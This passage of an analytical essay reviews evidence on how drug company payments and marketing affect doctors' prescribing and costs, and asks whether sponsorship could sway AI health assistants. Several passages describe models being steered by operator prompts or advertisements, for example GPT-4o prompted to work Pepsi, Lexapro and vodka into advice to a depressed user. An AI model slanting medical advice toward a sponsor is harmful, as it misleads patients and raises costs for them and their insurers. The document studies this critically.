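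Spurling, Mansfield and colleagues (2010) were more cautious in an earlier review, *Information from Pharmaceutical Companies and the Quality, Quantity, and Cost of Physicians' Prescribing*. They found 29 studies of sales visits. Seventeen reported only increases in prescribing and none reported a decrease, but they declined to say how far the companies' information had caused the increases. The reviews differ more over how much weight to give many similar studies than over the direction of the findings. If most of the studies share a flaw that pushes their results the same way, their agreement is weak evidence.

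### How selection alone can produce the pattern

The shared flaw is a failure to account for how drug companies choose which doctors to visit. Companies use the prescribing data they buy, and can concentrate on doctors who already favour the drug or whose patients are likely to need it. Carey, Lieber and Miller (2020), in *Drug Firms' Payments and Physicians' Prescribing Behavior in Medicare Part D*, found that doctors who would later receive a payment for a drug were already prescribing about 9 per cent more of it, measured by spending, than doctors who never received one. More than half of the studies that Mitchell and colleagues reviewed did not account for this targeting.

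*Influence of pharmaceutical marketing on Medicare prescriptions in the District of Columbia* acknowledges that companies may be giving gifts to doctors who already prescribe expensive drugs, but argues that the gifts would still help to maintain prescribing that benefits the industry. This argument assumes what it needs to prove, which is that the doctors would have prescribed less without the gifts.

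An invented example shows how much selection alone can make prescribing differ between doctors who receive lunches and those who don't. Suppose 200 doctors each write 100 prescriptions a year for blood pressure drugs. Of these doctors, 100 are enthusiasts who choose the sponsor's drug for 30 of their prescriptions, and 100 are sceptics who choose it for 10. A sales representative brings lunch to 80 of the enthusiasts and 20 of the sceptics, and the lunches have no effect on what they prescribe.

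| | Doctors who had lunch | Doctors who did not |
|---|---|---|
| Enthusiasts | 80 | 20 |
| Sceptics | 20 | 80 |
| Average prescriptions for the sponsor's drug, per 100 | 26 | 14 |

The doctors who had lunch prescribe the drug nearly twice as often as those who didn't. The odds ratio is about 2.2, matching the largest that DeJong and colleagues found for a single meal.

The same example can produce a dose-response relationship. Suppose the representative returns to the friendliest offices, so that 60 of the enthusiasts but only 5 of the sceptics get four lunches, and the rest of the lunch group get one. Doctors then prescribe the drug 14 times in 100 with no lunch, about 21 times with one and about 28 times with four. This gradient only reflects which offices the representative chose to revisit, though it would be strong evidence of an effect in a trial that assigned lunches at random. The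 25 dose-response findings in the review are therefore weaker evidence than they seem.

### What a before-and-after comparison removes

A researcher who also has records from the year before the lunches can compare each doctor's prescribing in the two years. In the example, the lunch group prescribed the drug 26 times in 100 in both years and the other group 14 times in 100, so the comparison correctly shows no effect. If the lunches had added one prescription in 100, the comparison would have shown the lunch group rising from 26 to 27, while records from the second year alone would have shown a gap of 13 between the groups.

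Economists call this a difference-in-differences design, because it compares the change in one group with the change in another. It removes the effect of anything constant about a doctor, including a long-standing fondness for a drug, but not the effect of a fondness that is growing. Suppose the enthusiasts are growing fonder of the drug regardless of the lunches, and choose it 32 times in the second year instead of 30. The average rises by 1.6 in the lunch group, which has more enthusiasts, and by 0.4 in the other group. The difference of 1.2 would look like an effect of the lunches, even though they had none.

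Researchers can look for growing enthusiasm by comparing the two groups' prescribing in earlier periods. If the enthusiasts' use had been climbing at the same rate all along, the gap between the groups would have been widening before the payment. If the groups moved in parallel until the payment and separated afterwards, growing enthusiasm is a less likely explanation. The check cannot detect cases where a representative visits in the week a doctor was going to switch anyway, perhaps because the doctor had asked the company for information.

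*Association between industry payments and prescriptions of long-acting insulin* indicates how much the choice of comparison matters. The study covers 102,590 doctors, matched so that those with and without payments in 2016 had similar measured characteristics. In 2017, the doctors who had received payments wrote prescriptions that led to 57.8 more insulin claims per doctor than those who had not. But when the researchers compared changes from 2016 to 2017, the difference was only 2.4 claims per doctor.

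The smaller figure may be too low. If payments during 2016, the baseline year, had already raised prescribing that year, the comparison would subtract part of the real effect along with the selection bias. Monthly records largely avoid this problem because they show when each payment arrived.

### Following the same doctors month by month

Carey, Lieber and Miller used monthly records from 2013 to 2015, covering 574 promoted drugs and a random 20 per cent of Medicare Part D patients. Their model gave each combination of doctor and drug its own starting level. It also allowed each drug's overall use to change from month to month, so that the effect of a national advertising campaign would not be mistaken for the effect of a payment. They dropped doctors who had received a payment for the drug before August 2014, which left about a year of earlier records to check whether prescribing was already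 changing before the first payment.

Before the payment, recipients' prescribing followed the same course as that of doctors who were never paid. Recipients began prescribing more of the drug in the month of the payment, and the increase lasted about nine months before fading. Over the year, the number of patients taking the drug was 1.8 per cent higher than average and spending on it was 7.6 per cent higher. Spending rose more than patient numbers because the effect was concentrated in expensive drugs.

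These percentages reflect the first payment and any later ones, because recipients averaged 2.8 payments for the drug over twelve months. Most payments were small. Carey, Lieber and Miller found nearly as large a rise in spending when they looked only at payments of $20 or less.

Even a rise of this size pays for the visits. Carey, Lieber and Miller estimate that the company spends about $596 per doctor over the year, including the representative's time, and gains about $3,051 in extra revenue. They call the calculation speculative because it assumes that patients outside Medicare respond in the same way. Most other published estimates of the return on sales visits are higher.

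In *Nothing for Something*, Carey, Daly and Li (2024) applied almost the same method to cancer drugs that doctors administer directly to patients. Two-thirds of the doctors in their sample received at least one payment for a cancer drug between 2014 and 2018, and 97 per cent of the payments were meals. Again, spending on the promoted drug showed no trend before the payment. It jumped in the month of the payment, averaged 4.1 per cent higher over the following year and then returned to its old level.

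In this study, fewer than one recipient in ten had another payment for the same drug within twelve months, so the figure is closer to the effect of a single lunch. Carey, Daly and Li had to exclude doctors who see representatives all the time, because they needed a year of records without payments before each payment they studied. Their result therefore applies to occasional marketing, which may be the least influential kind.

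*The cost of influence* (2024) reports that, for diabetes drugs, each dollar a doctor received from drug companies raised drug costs by $23. The figures from Carey, Lieber and Miller imply a similar ratio for Part D as a whole, with about $50 of payments leading to about $1,200 of extra spending in a year. The ratio is unlikely to hold for large sums, such as a $1,000 dinner, because small payments appear to have nearly as much effect as large ones.

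The effect of payments can also differ greatly between doctors, which an average doesn't show. In the 2026 conference paper *The role of physician altruism in the physician-industry relationship*, Huang, Li and Basu linked the payment and prescribing records of 267 US doctors to an experiment in which the doctors divided real money between themselves and a stranger. They classed 18 per cent of the doctors as altruistic, meaning they gave the stranger's gains clearly more weight than their own. The others received an average of $1,775 a year more from industry, and only they prescribed more of a drug after receiving a payment related to it.

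The exception was heart and circulation drugs with few close substitutes, which both groups prescribed more after a payment. Huang and colleagues think the representatives may have been giving doctors useful information about those drugs. Only about 48 doctors in the sample counted as altruistic, so the contrast between the groups needs to be tested again in a larger sample. The altruistic doctors' prescribing had also followed a different trend before the payments, which Huang and colleagues interpret as a sign that companies were targeting them selectively. When the comparison included only doctors who received a payment at some point, that earlier difference disappeared, but the two groups still responded differently to payments.

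### Doctors who receive nothing themselves

Payments may also influence doctors who never take any. Agha and Zeltzer (2019), in *Drug Diffusion Through Peer Networks*, studied three new anticoagulants, drugs that prevent blood clots, from 2014 to 2016. Companies gave about a quarter of doctors food or travel for a given drug, and the median meal was worth $13. They paid only 0.3 per cent of doctors for speaking, consulting or similar services, but those doctors received an average of $38,261 over the three years. Most of these highly paid doctors were heart specialists who shared patients with many other doctors.

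Each quarter with a speaking or consulting payment raised a doctor's prescribing of the drug by 6 per cent, and each quarter with a free meal raised it by 5 per cent. Agha and Zeltzer also studied the highly paid doctors' peers, defined as doctors who shared at least 11 Medicare patients with them in a year. After each payment, peers prescribed about 1.8 per cent more of the drug. Because the highly paid doctors averaged 62 peers, the payment produced about three times as many extra prescriptions among the peers as from the recipient.

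Targeting is less of a worry in this design than in studies of the recipients, because the company picked the speaker but not her peers. Peers may still resemble each other, or attend the same conference and hear the same news. Agha and Zeltzer allowed for local trends in each drug's use and, in a separate check, matched the highly paid doctors with similar doctors in the same area. The peer effect stayed about the same size or grew slightly.

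Agha and Zeltzer's study is weaker in one respect than the two by Carey and her co-authors. The anticoagulants were new and becoming more popular, and doctors who later received payments were already prescribing them more before the first payment arrived, as were their peers. Agha and Zeltzer subtracted a straight-line trend and found that prescribing rose faster after the payment. If some of these doctors' prescribing would have accelerated anyway, the correction would be too small and the estimates too high.

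The peer effect was more than three times as large between doctors who shared many patients as between those who shared few, and it was about the same whether or not they worked in the same practice. Agha and Zeltzer infer that doctors learn by seeing what a colleague has prescribed. But part of the rise among peers may come from family doctors renewing prescriptions that a heart specialist had started, since patients who had taken no anticoagulant in the previous year accounted for only 8 to 10 per cent of the overall effect of payments.

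Agha and Zeltzer estimate that, over three years, payments of all kinds raised prescriptions for these anticoagulants by 23 per cent and increased the market from $6.2 billion to $7.6 billion. Peers of the paid doctors accounted for about a quarter of the increase. A patient whose doctor has no payments listed in Open Payments may therefore still receive a prescription that resulted from a payment to another doctor.

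### When hospitals restrict sales visits

In all of these studies, the drug company decided who received a payment and when. When a hospital restricts sales visits, the decision is the hospital's, and the rule covers doctors who enjoy the visits as well as those who avoid them. Some US academic medical centres (hospitals attached to medical schools) introduced such rules between 2006 and 2012. Before that, most evidence on sales visits came from comparisons open to the selection problem. Exceptions included a 2009 study of asthma inhalers by Søndergaard and colleagues, which appears in the review *Association between physicians' interaction with pharmaceutical companies and their clinical practices*. They found an odds ratio of 2.39 in favour of the promoted inhaler from a representative's first visit to a general practitioner.

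In *Association Between Academic Medical Center Pharmaceutical Detailing Policies and Physician Prescribing*, Larkin, Ang and colleagues (2017) compared 2,126 doctors at 19 academic medical centres in five states with 24,593 similar doctors not covered by a detailing policy, before and after the policies began. The data included more than 16 million prescriptions in eight drug classes. They measured each drug's market share, which is the percentage of a doctor's prescriptions within a class that went to that drug.

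Before the policies, the average drug that representatives were promoting had a market share of 19.3 per cent. After the policies began, its share fell by 1.67 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.18 to 2.18), or about 9 per cent, relative to the comparison doctors. The fall was statistically significant in six of the eight drug classes, all except diabetes drugs and antipsychotics. The average drug that representatives were not promoting gained 0.84 percentage points.

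The results depended heavily on what the policy contained. Eleven centres limited gifts, restricted representatives' access to the buildings and set out how they would enforce the rules, and prescribing changed significantly at eight of them. Among the eight centres whose policies lacked at least one of these elements, prescribing changed significantly at only one. If the content of the policy made no difference, a split this uneven would occur by chance about one time in fifty.

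That does not prove the extra restrictions caused the difference. Nobody assigned the policies at random, and a hospital that writes and enforces strict rules may also push its doctors towards cheaper drugs in other ways. A smaller centre is also less likely to show a statistically significant change even if its doctors respond just as much.

Rea (2017), in *Restricting Pharmaceutical Reps' Marketing Tactics Changes Physician Prescribing Behavior*, reported for Carnegie Mellon University that no centre banned sales visits altogether and that the most common restriction was a ban on meals and other small gifts. Larkin told Rea that the gifts themselves may matter, since prescribing changed while the visits continued. The pattern across centres only partly supports this, because the changes occurred almost entirely at centres that limited both gifts and access and enforced those limits. Larkin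 also said that the study could not definitively prove causation, but that the evidence was as definitive as possible without a randomised trial.

### How large the effect is

The before-and-after studies support an effect of a few per cent. When a drug company starts giving a doctor occasional meals, spending on the promoted drug among her patients rises by roughly 4 to 8 per cent over the next year, and the number of patients taking it rises by about 2 per cent in the Part D data. That rise in patients amounts to about one extra Part D patient at any given time for every eight doctors, after scaling up from the 20 per cent sample. These effects are far smaller than a reader would expect from DeJong and colleagues' odds ratios, and selection probably explains much of the difference.

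Selection may not explain all of it. The before-and-after studies measure the effect of a new payment, so they exclude many doctors who have been having lunch with representatives for years. If those lunches built up a lasting preference, it would appear in DeJong and colleagues' snapshot but not in the later studies. Research by Grennan and colleagues, which Agha and Zeltzer discuss, suggests that this effect could be large. They used differences between hospitals' bans on promotional meals to estimate the influence of the whole relationship between companies and doctors, and found that payments raised heart specialists' prescribing of the promoted statin by 73 per cent. But hospitals that ban such meals may differ from others in many ways, so the effect of the whole relationship is much less certain than the smaller effect of one more lunch.

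Larkin and colleagues' result is a difference between two probabilities, like Qiu and Mei's measure of commercial influence on assistants. It is about 0.017. In the test of 12 models that Shryock reported, a labelled drug advertisement moved the share of answers by 0.126, about seven times as much. The two results are not directly comparable, because the advertisement was present each time the models answered, while the hospital policies only reduced contact with representatives, and some of the doctors may have had little contact to begin with.

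None of the main studies assigned payments at random, so part of the effect could come from representatives timing payments to when doctors were already likely to prescribe more. Most of the evidence also concerns older Americans. An increase in prescribing shows that promotion had an influence, but the size of the increase does not show whether patients were better or worse off.

The studies also provide little evidence about which part of a sales visit affects prescribing. Open Payments records meals but not free samples or visits at which the doctor accepted nothing. The rise in prescribing after a $13 lunch could therefore come from the food, what the representative said during the meal, or both.

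## When a changed recommendation is a worse one

The second premise is that commercial influence often makes care worse for patients or more expensive for whoever pays. Counting prescriptions cannot test this, because a doctor who prescribes more of a drug after a free lunch may be prescribing worse or better than before. Comparing recommendations with and without a payment measures only influence. To find distortion, researchers also need a standard for judging which recommendation was better, which depends on what the promoted drug replaced.

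### What the promoted drug replaced

In 2011 a sales representative might have persuaded a heart specialist to switch a patient from Lipitor to Crestor, two brand-name statins for lowering cholesterol. *No Free Lunch?* (Grennan, Myers and colleagues, 2024) reports that a 30-day supply cost an average of $139.50 for Lipitor and $137.10 for Crestor. Most patients could take either, so the switch would usually have left them no worse off. That judgment relies on prices and on treatment guidelines, which establish that both drugs suit the condition. It also depends on the patient's preferences. Guidelines may accept two blood pressure drugs, one of which can cause a dry cough and the other swollen ankles, but a professional singer would probably want to avoid the one that can cause a cough.

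By 2012 a generic version of Lipitor, atorvastatin, was on sale. It had the same active ingredient and cost $32.50, while Lipitor cost $164. A doctor who kept prescribing Lipitor was giving patients the same benefit at five times the price. That choice can be judged almost entirely on price, provided the price includes the insurer's share as well as the patient's.

Promotion can also displace a better treatment. *Origins of the Opioid Crisis and Its Enduring Impacts* (Alpert, Evans and colleagues, 2021) describes how Purdue Pharma marketed its opioid painkiller OxyContin to family doctors for long-term pain unrelated to cancer, a previously untapped market for opioids. For many of these patients, the alternative was a treatment with far less risk of addiction. Detecting this kind of harm requires comparing what happened to patients who took the drug with what would have happened to them otherwise,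 which a price comparison cannot show.

In the fourth case, the patient was going without treatment she needed. For example, a commercial for the antidepressant Zoloft might prompt a woman with undiagnosed depression to see a doctor. Guidelines can show whether she needed treatment, and outcomes can show whether it helped. She may be better off even if a cheaper antidepressant would have worked just as well.

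### How a small shift becomes a large bill

Suppose a million patients ask an assistant which statin to discuss with their doctors, and each would do equally well on Crestor or generic atorvastatin. (Crestor is a better example than Lipitor because American pharmacists can often substitute generic atorvastatin for Lipitor but not for Crestor.) In 2012, a 30-day supply of Crestor cost $160.30, which was $127.80 more than generic atorvastatin, or about $1,534 more over twelve supplies.

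Without a sponsor, the assistant names Crestor in 10 answers out of 100. With one, it names Crestor in 12. If patients end up taking the drug the assistant names, the extra cost is:

1,000,000 × 0.02 × $1,534 = about $30.7 million a year

This shift of two percentage points is close to the 1.67 points that Larkin and colleagues found when hospitals restricted sales visits. The bill would be smaller in practice, at about $7.7 million if only a quarter of the patients ended up with the drug the assistant named. Insurers also negotiate confidential rebates on brand-name drugs. If the rebate were 26.3 per cent, as Grennan and colleagues assume, the full $30.7 million would fall to about $20.6 million.

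The patients would notice little of this. Their share was $33.10 a month for Crestor and $9.70 for the generic, so they would pay $23.40 of the $127.80 difference. Insurers would pay the rest and recover it through premiums and taxes. No single answer would look wrong, and a reviewer who sampled 100 answers would expect to see Crestor 12 times instead of 10, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

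### Lunches for heart specialists

Grennan and colleagues tried to work out whether drug company meals do more harm than good. They studied the statins that about 12,250 heart specialists prescribed to Medicare patients in 2011 and 2012. Two-thirds of the specialists had accepted a meal from Pfizer, which makes Lipitor, or AstraZeneca, which makes Crestor.

To account for companies choosing which doctors to target, they used the conflict-of-interest rules at academic medical centres. Where a centre has strict rules, companies find the whole area less rewarding and send fewer representatives, so even nearby doctors the rules don't cover get fewer meals. Comparing these doctors across areas gives an estimate of the effect of a lasting relationship with a company, as long as the areas are otherwise similar after adjustment. Among the doctors the companies chose, such a relationship raised prescribing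 of the promoted statin by 54 per cent, less than their earlier estimate of 73 per cent.

When Grennan and colleagues simulated a ban on meals, use of the two brand-name statins fell by 19 per cent and use of all statins fell by 5 per cent. About 42 per cent of the extra brand-name prescriptions produced by the meals had replaced generics. These switches mostly just raised costs, though some of the patients may have needed a stronger statin than the generics available in 2011. The other 58 per cent had gone to people who would otherwise have taken no statin.

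Whether the extra treatment was worth the money depends on how much patients needed it. Fully following the American College of Cardiology's 2013 guidelines would have raised statin use by 24 per cent, which suggests many people who needed statins were not taking them. Grennan and colleagues calculated how much doctors and patients would have to undervalue statins, in dollars per month of treatment, for the meals to do more good than harm.

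| Whose gains and losses count | Undervaluation needed |
|---|---|
| Patients, insurers and drug companies together | More than $18 |
| Patients, counting only what they pay at the pharmacy | More than $46 |
| Patients, also counting what insurers pay, which returns to them as premiums and taxes | More than $225 |

They estimated the actual figure from a British trial in which older patients who took statins faithfully for five years could expect to gain about 0.69 years of life. Using conservative assumptions about the value of a year of life and how many people keep taking their pills, they put the benefit at $516 a month, $368 more than the value implied by doctors' prescribing. Because $368 is above all three thresholds, they concluded that the meals had benefited patients overall.

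This is the best evidence that payments can improve care, but it depends heavily on the $368 figure. The people in the trial had heart disease, other blocked arteries or diabetes, and the specialists' Medicare patients may have had less to gain. Grennan and colleagues calculate that the conclusion holds if at least 61 per cent of the Medicare patients benefited as much as the people in the trial, even if the rest gained nothing. If doctors had already been prescribing statins correctly, the meals would have left patients worse off and mainly enriched the two companies. Grennan and colleagues warn against applying the result to other drugs.

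It would be even harder to apply to a sponsored assistant. The meals helped because they brought doctors information or reminders about a treatment that too few patients were getting. An assistant is already talking to the patient and can suggest asking about a generic statin without being paid by a drug company. A sponsored answer should therefore be compared with a good unsponsored one, which leaves much less for a sponsor to improve. The exception is an assistant that could not exist without the sponsor's money.

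### Advertising that also helps rival drugs

Television commercials can also bring untreated people to a doctor. *Positive Spillovers and Free Riding in Advertising of Prescription Pharmaceuticals* (Shapiro, 2018) compares antidepressant sales from 1997 to 2003 in neighbouring counties on opposite sides of television market borders. People in these counties lead similar lives but see different local commercials. Across 153 borders, a drug's sales rose when its maker advertised more, and rose by a smaller amount when its rivals did.

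Shapiro estimated that an extra dollar of Zoloft advertising per 100 people led to about 70,000 more antidepressant prescriptions in the same month, only about 20,000 of them for Zoloft. The effect on brand choice was mostly gone after two months, while the effect on total antidepressant use lasted about six. This is probably because viewers remember the description of depression but forget the brand, and a doctor then chooses the drug.

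More prescriptions are good only if the right people get them, and the 2018 study did not measure that. In *Promoting Wellness or Waste?*, Shapiro (2022) used the television borders again, this time to study absence from work. A 10 per cent increase in antidepressant advertising led to 0.3 per cent more new prescriptions, costing $32 million, and then to a fall in absenteeism worth about $770 million. Shapiro found no effect on drug prices, adverse effects or how often patients switched drugs.

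These results are evidence against the common assumption that drug advertising mainly sends healthy people for pills they don't need. But the benefit is surprisingly large, at about $24 for every dollar of new prescriptions. It was measured through absenteeism, which leaves out anyone without a job, and finding it in a direct measure of depression would be reassuring. The viewers also had to see a doctor, who could choose a different drug or none, whereas advertising in an assistant for doctors would reach the person who makes that choice.

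### OxyContin and overdose deaths

Purdue launched OxyContin in January 1996 with an unusually large marketing campaign, which included false claims that the drug had little potential for abuse. At the time, five states (California, Idaho, Illinois, New York and Texas) required doctors to prescribe such drugs on triplicate forms, with one copy going to a state monitoring agency. Doctors disliked the forms. Purdue's market research recommended promoting OxyContin only in the other states, according to court documents that Alpert and colleagues obtained.

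Alpert and colleagues used this difference in paperwork to estimate the effect of the drug's launch and marketing. Before 1996, overdose death rates followed similar trends in the two groups of states, though they were higher in the five with triplicate forms. By 2000 the other states were receiving more than 2.5 times as much OxyContin per person, and their overdose deaths were growing faster. Alpert and colleagues estimate that the other states would have had 34 per cent fewer overdose deaths and 45 per cent fewer opioid deaths from 1996 to 2017 if they had required triplicate forms when OxyContin was launched.

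Lighter marketing explains the five states' advantage better than any caution about opioids that the forms themselves encouraged in doctors. Indiana and Michigan had dropped their own triplicate forms in 1994, two years before the launch, and their overdose deaths went on to grow about as fast as in states that had never used them. The five states had also abandoned their forms by 2004 and kept their advantage. The evidence has gaps, because only five states had the forms at the launch and Alpert and colleagues had to infer from company documents that Purdue marketed less there in the early years.

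*Association of Pharmaceutical Industry Marketing of Opioid Products With Mortality* (Hadland, Rivera-Aguirre and colleagues, 2019) provides weaker evidence from a later period. From August 2013 to December 2015, companies spent $39.7 million promoting opioids to 67,507 doctors in 2,208 US counties. Hadland and colleagues compared this spending with deaths from prescription opioids a year later, adjusting for age, income and other differences between counties. Deaths were 18 per cent higher for each standard deviation (a typical difference between counties) increase in the number of payments per resident, but only 9 per cent higher for each standard deviation increase in their dollar value.

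Hadland and colleagues found that prescribing rates accounted for between 3 and 26 per cent of the link between marketing and deaths, depending on how they measured marketing. If marketing causes deaths by increasing prescriptions, prescribing rates should account for most of the link. Other differences between the counties may explain much of the rest. The researchers could not rule out that companies had concentrated their marketing on counties where prescribing and deaths were already high, and they could not separate appropriate prescriptions from inappropriate ones.

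OxyContin is an extreme case, so it cannot show how often promotion displaces better treatment, but it does show a weakness in using official guidance as the standard. The drug's first label, which US regulators had approved, stated that its slow absorption "is believed to reduce the abuse liability of a drug", and treatment guidelines were encouraging doctors to use opioids more freely. The deaths that proved this advice bad came years later. An assistant that faithfully summarised those sources in the late 1990s would have repeated the error, and a reviewer who checked its answers against them would have found nothing wrong.

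### Is it harmless to choose among acceptable drugs?

A defender of sponsorship could reply that an assistant differs from a Purdue sales representative because, if it recommends only drugs that a careful doctor might prescribe, the sponsor only influences the choice between equally good options. This reply matters because, in the test of 12 AI models that Shryock reported, the advertisements mostly changed which acceptable drug the models recommended.

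A recommendation changed by sponsorship is sometimes no worse than the original. Sponsorship does no harm to a patient's care or to anyone's budget if she needs a drug and the sponsor's drug would work as well for her as the one she would otherwise have taken, costs her and her insurer no more, and fits her preferences at least as well. She might still resent learning that money decided the choice, but that wouldn't make the advice worse.

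A list of acceptable drugs doesn't establish any of this. Guidelines describe what suits most people with a condition, and often accept drugs with very different prices and side effects. Crestor and generic atorvastatin could both be on the list, yet the choice between them produced the $30.7 million bill.

Equal cost is probably the hardest condition to meet, because companies have the most reason to promote drugs that earn a large profit per sale. In the statin market that Grennan and colleagues studied, generic manufacturers bought no meals for doctors. Even the 2011 switch from Lipitor to Crestor was harmless only for patients who needed one of the stronger statins. Other patients could have taken an older generic for about $13 a month, roughly a tenth of the price of either brand.

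## Why doctors are swayed, and whether a language model could be

The third premise is that sponsorship can change an assistant's answers. Researchers have proposed five reasons why payments influence doctors: they feel they should return gifts, they tend to read evidence in their own favour, they become familiar with a brand, they receive one-sided information, and they believe they are immune to influence. Only some of these reasons could apply to a language model.

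### The duty to return a gift

Accepting a gift usually makes people feel that they should give something back. Katz, Caplan and Merz (2003), in *All Gifts Large and Small*, collected examples from outside medicine. Shoppers who received a 50-cent key chain on entering a pharmacy spent 17 per cent more, and a veterans' charity raised its response rate from about 18 to 35 per cent by enclosing address labels with its appeals. Katz and colleagues argued that pens and doughnuts from drug companies must also influence doctors, but acknowledged that nobody had tested how such small gifts affect prescribing. (A gift from Pfizer had partly funded their own research.)

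Studies of prescribing cannot separate this cause from others, such as the information a representative gives over lunch or the hope of more lunches. *You Owe Me* (Malmendier and Schmidt, 2012) notes that Jason Dana and George Loewenstein made this point about the research on gifts in 2003.

Malmendier and Schmidt ruled out the other explanations in a laboratory experiment. Participants earned a fixed wage for choosing between two products on behalf of a client. The products were simple lotteries, so it was easy to see which was better. Before the choice, one of the two producers could give the decision maker a small sum. The producer did not yet know how good its product was, and everyone changed partners anonymously after each round, so the decision maker had no reason to read the gift as a sign of quality or expect more gifts. When the giver's product was clearly worse, almost half of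 the decision makers who had received a gift chose it. Fewer than one in ten chose such a product when gifts were impossible.

The effect depended on someone else bearing the cost, since participants choosing for themselves did not pick a much worse product when given a gift. A gift three times as large influenced participants less than the small one. Similarly, Carey, Lieber and Miller found that payments of $20 or less raise drug spending nearly as much as larger ones.

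This is good evidence that a sense of obligation can bias advice on its own, but poor evidence of how strongly it affects doctors. The published version of the experiment involved 740 undergraduates in Munich who never met their clients (Romagnoli, 2017, *You owe me*). Doctors meet their patients and have a professional duty to them.

A language model has no counterpart to this sense of obligation, though it might imitate gratitude if its context described a gift. An operator can instead sway the model's advice with an instruction. For *Fake Friends and Sponsored Ads*, Erickson (2025) prompted ChatGPT to work products into its advice to a fictional user with symptoms of depression. The answers recommended Pepsi, the antidepressant Lexapro and vodka.

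Erickson wrote the prompts to get these answers, so they do not show what ChatGPT does by default. The model was GPT-4o, and a newer model might refuse to suggest vodka. It would have less reason to refuse an instruction to mention one of two suitable blood pressure drugs first. Such an instruction would be more dependable for a sponsor than buying a doctor lunch, because it specifies exactly what the sponsor wants in return.

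### Reading the evidence in one's own favour

Dana and Loewenstein attributed the influence of gifts to self-serving bias, an unintended tendency to weigh evidence in favour of conclusions that benefit oneself. Dana later reviewed the psychology in *How Psychological Research Can Inform Policies for Dealing with Conflicts of Interest*, an appendix to the Institute of Medicine's 2009 report.

In one experiment that Dana describes, participants read the file of a real lawsuit, took the side of the plaintiff or the defendant, and tried to agree on a settlement. Delay cost both sides money, and everyone earned more for correctly predicting what a neutral judge would award. The plaintiffs still predicted much higher awards than the defendants did. In a later version, participants learned which side they were on only after reading the file, and far more of them settled, so the bias seems to enter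 while people take in the evidence.

Professional advice shows a similar pattern. Gneezy, Saccardo and colleagues (2020), in *Bribing the Self*, asked advisers to recommend one of two investments and paid them a commission that depended on their choice. Advisers who learned about the commission before evaluating the investments were more likely to give biased advice than those who learned about it afterwards.

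The bias can also outlast the payment. In *Removing Commissions Does not Restore Impartial Advice*, Chen and Gesche (2016) offered some advisers a small bonus for recommending a very risky investment, and more than half of them recommended it. When the same advisers advised a second client with no bonus, 30 per cent still recommended it. Advisers who had never been offered a bonus almost never did. Those who had been offered one were also nearly three times as likely to choose the investment for themselves. Chen and Gesche think changing their advice would have forced these advisers to admit that the money had swayed them.

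Evidence from doctors is thinner. In *Because I'm Worth It*, Sah and Loewenstein found that reminding trainee doctors of the sacrifices they had made for their training increased their stated willingness to accept industry gifts. This shows how doctors justify taking gifts, but not how they read a trial report afterwards. Dana accepts that laboratory tasks differ greatly from treatment decisions, but notes that professional auditors showed much the same bias as students.

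A model has no income, and so no financial self-interest, but the order in which it receives information still matters. A line about a sponsor can affect the model's summary of the trials only if the model reads the line before writing the summary. An operator could have the model assess the evidence first and add any advertisement afterwards, much as Gneezy and colleagues told advisers about the commission after they had assessed the options.

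The people who run the company can be swayed by ordinary self-interest. Dana uses the psychologist Thomas Gilovich's observation that people ask "Can I believe this?" about welcome claims and "Must I believe this?" about unwelcome ones. A manager who reads that a more profitable version of the assistant is just as accurate may ask only "Can I believe this?"

A model can also keep a commercial preference after the payments stop. If its training rewarded sales of a partner's products, ending the partnership would not change the model until someone retrained or replaced it. The advisers in Chen and Gesche's study also kept giving biased advice after their payments stopped, but they did so to protect their self-image.

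### Familiar names and one-sided information

Drug companies put brand names on pens and notepads because people tend to prefer what they recognize. *Effect of Exposure to Small Pharmaceutical Promotional Items on Treatment Preferences* (Grande, Frosch and colleagues, 2009) tested this on 352 medical students. On some days the students signed in with a Lipitor clipboard and received their study number on Lipitor notepaper, and on other days both items were plain. A test then measured how quickly the students paired Lipitor and a rival statin, Zocor, with pleasant and unpleasant words.

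At the University of Miami, which allowed drug marketing, fourth-year students who had seen the logos leaned further towards Lipitor than those who had not (0.66 against 0.47 on the test's scale). At the University of Pennsylvania, which restricted marketing, the logos had the opposite effect (0.22 against 0.52). The logos had no significant effect on third-year students at either school, and they did not change students' openly stated preferences. The Miami result was only just statistically significant, and none of the students was prescribing, so this is weak evidence that branded notepads change treatment.

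Doctors' familiarity with a brand has a closer counterpart in language models than gifts do. Models learn from their training text which brands people write about most, and years of marketing can increase a brand's share of that text. An advertisement in a model's context can influence its answer immediately.

A model may also have something like the Pennsylvania students' scepticism. Qiu and Mei cite research in which AI shopping agents penalised products labelled "Sponsored" but favoured those the platform endorsed. If health assistants behave the same way, a labelled advertisement may be less persuasive than an unlabelled statement from the operator.

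One-sided information can mislead even an unbiased person. Suppose ten equally good trials compare two blood pressure drugs, and each drug comes out ahead in five. A doctor who hears only about the five that favour the sponsor's drug would reasonably conclude that it is better. Katz and colleagues cite research showing that sales representatives' information is often biased and sometimes dangerously misleading, and that doctors who rely more on commercial sources prescribe less in line with patients' needs. The second finding is only a correlation, and it may arise because doctors who struggle to keep up with research listen to representatives more.

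This cause applies to models in much the same way. If an assistant retrieves only the manufacturer's pages, it can summarise them accurately and still give a slanted answer. Qiu and Mei point out that most measures of answer quality detect false statements better than missing alternatives. They also cite research in which adding citations, quotations and statistics to a page increased its visibility in AI answers by up to about 40 per cent, so marketers have a reason to make promotional pages look like evidence.

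An assistant can find the other five trials more easily than a busy doctor can, because it can search for them in seconds and its training data may describe them. Whether it does depends on its training, its instructions and which sources the operator lets it search.

### Believing oneself immune

Steinman, Shlipak and McPhee (2001), in *Of principles and pens*, surveyed 117 trainee doctors in a university hospital programme, and 105 replied. Sixty-one per cent said drug company promotions did not influence their own prescribing, but only 16 per cent thought other doctors were equally unaffected. All thirteen trainees who thought it inappropriate to accept lunches at conferences had accepted them.

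The gap between 61 and 16 per cent does not prove that the trainees were deceiving themselves, because a doctor who resists promotion can truthfully say that it works on others. Dana cites more direct evidence from a study of 20 doctors whom two drug companies paid to attend seminars. Beforehand, all but one denied that the trip would influence them, but their hospital's use of the companies' two drugs then rose, even relative to national trends. The figures covered the whole hospital, so colleagues may have contributed to the increase. Dana's explanation for the denials is that people look for bias by examining their own thoughts, which does not reveal unconscious bias.

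People can sometimes recognize their own bias. Malmendier and Schmidt paid participants to estimate how often their choices had matched their clients' preferences, and on average the estimates were highly accurate. The participants still thought gifts influenced other people more than themselves. The products in the experiment were simple lotteries, though, so a bad choice was obvious. Many treatment decisions are close calls, and a doctor can usually find a respectable reason for the drug she chose.

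People who think they are immune to influence have less reason to guard against it, even though the belief does not bias their advice directly. A doctor who is sure that drug company lunches do not affect her may see no reason to turn them down.

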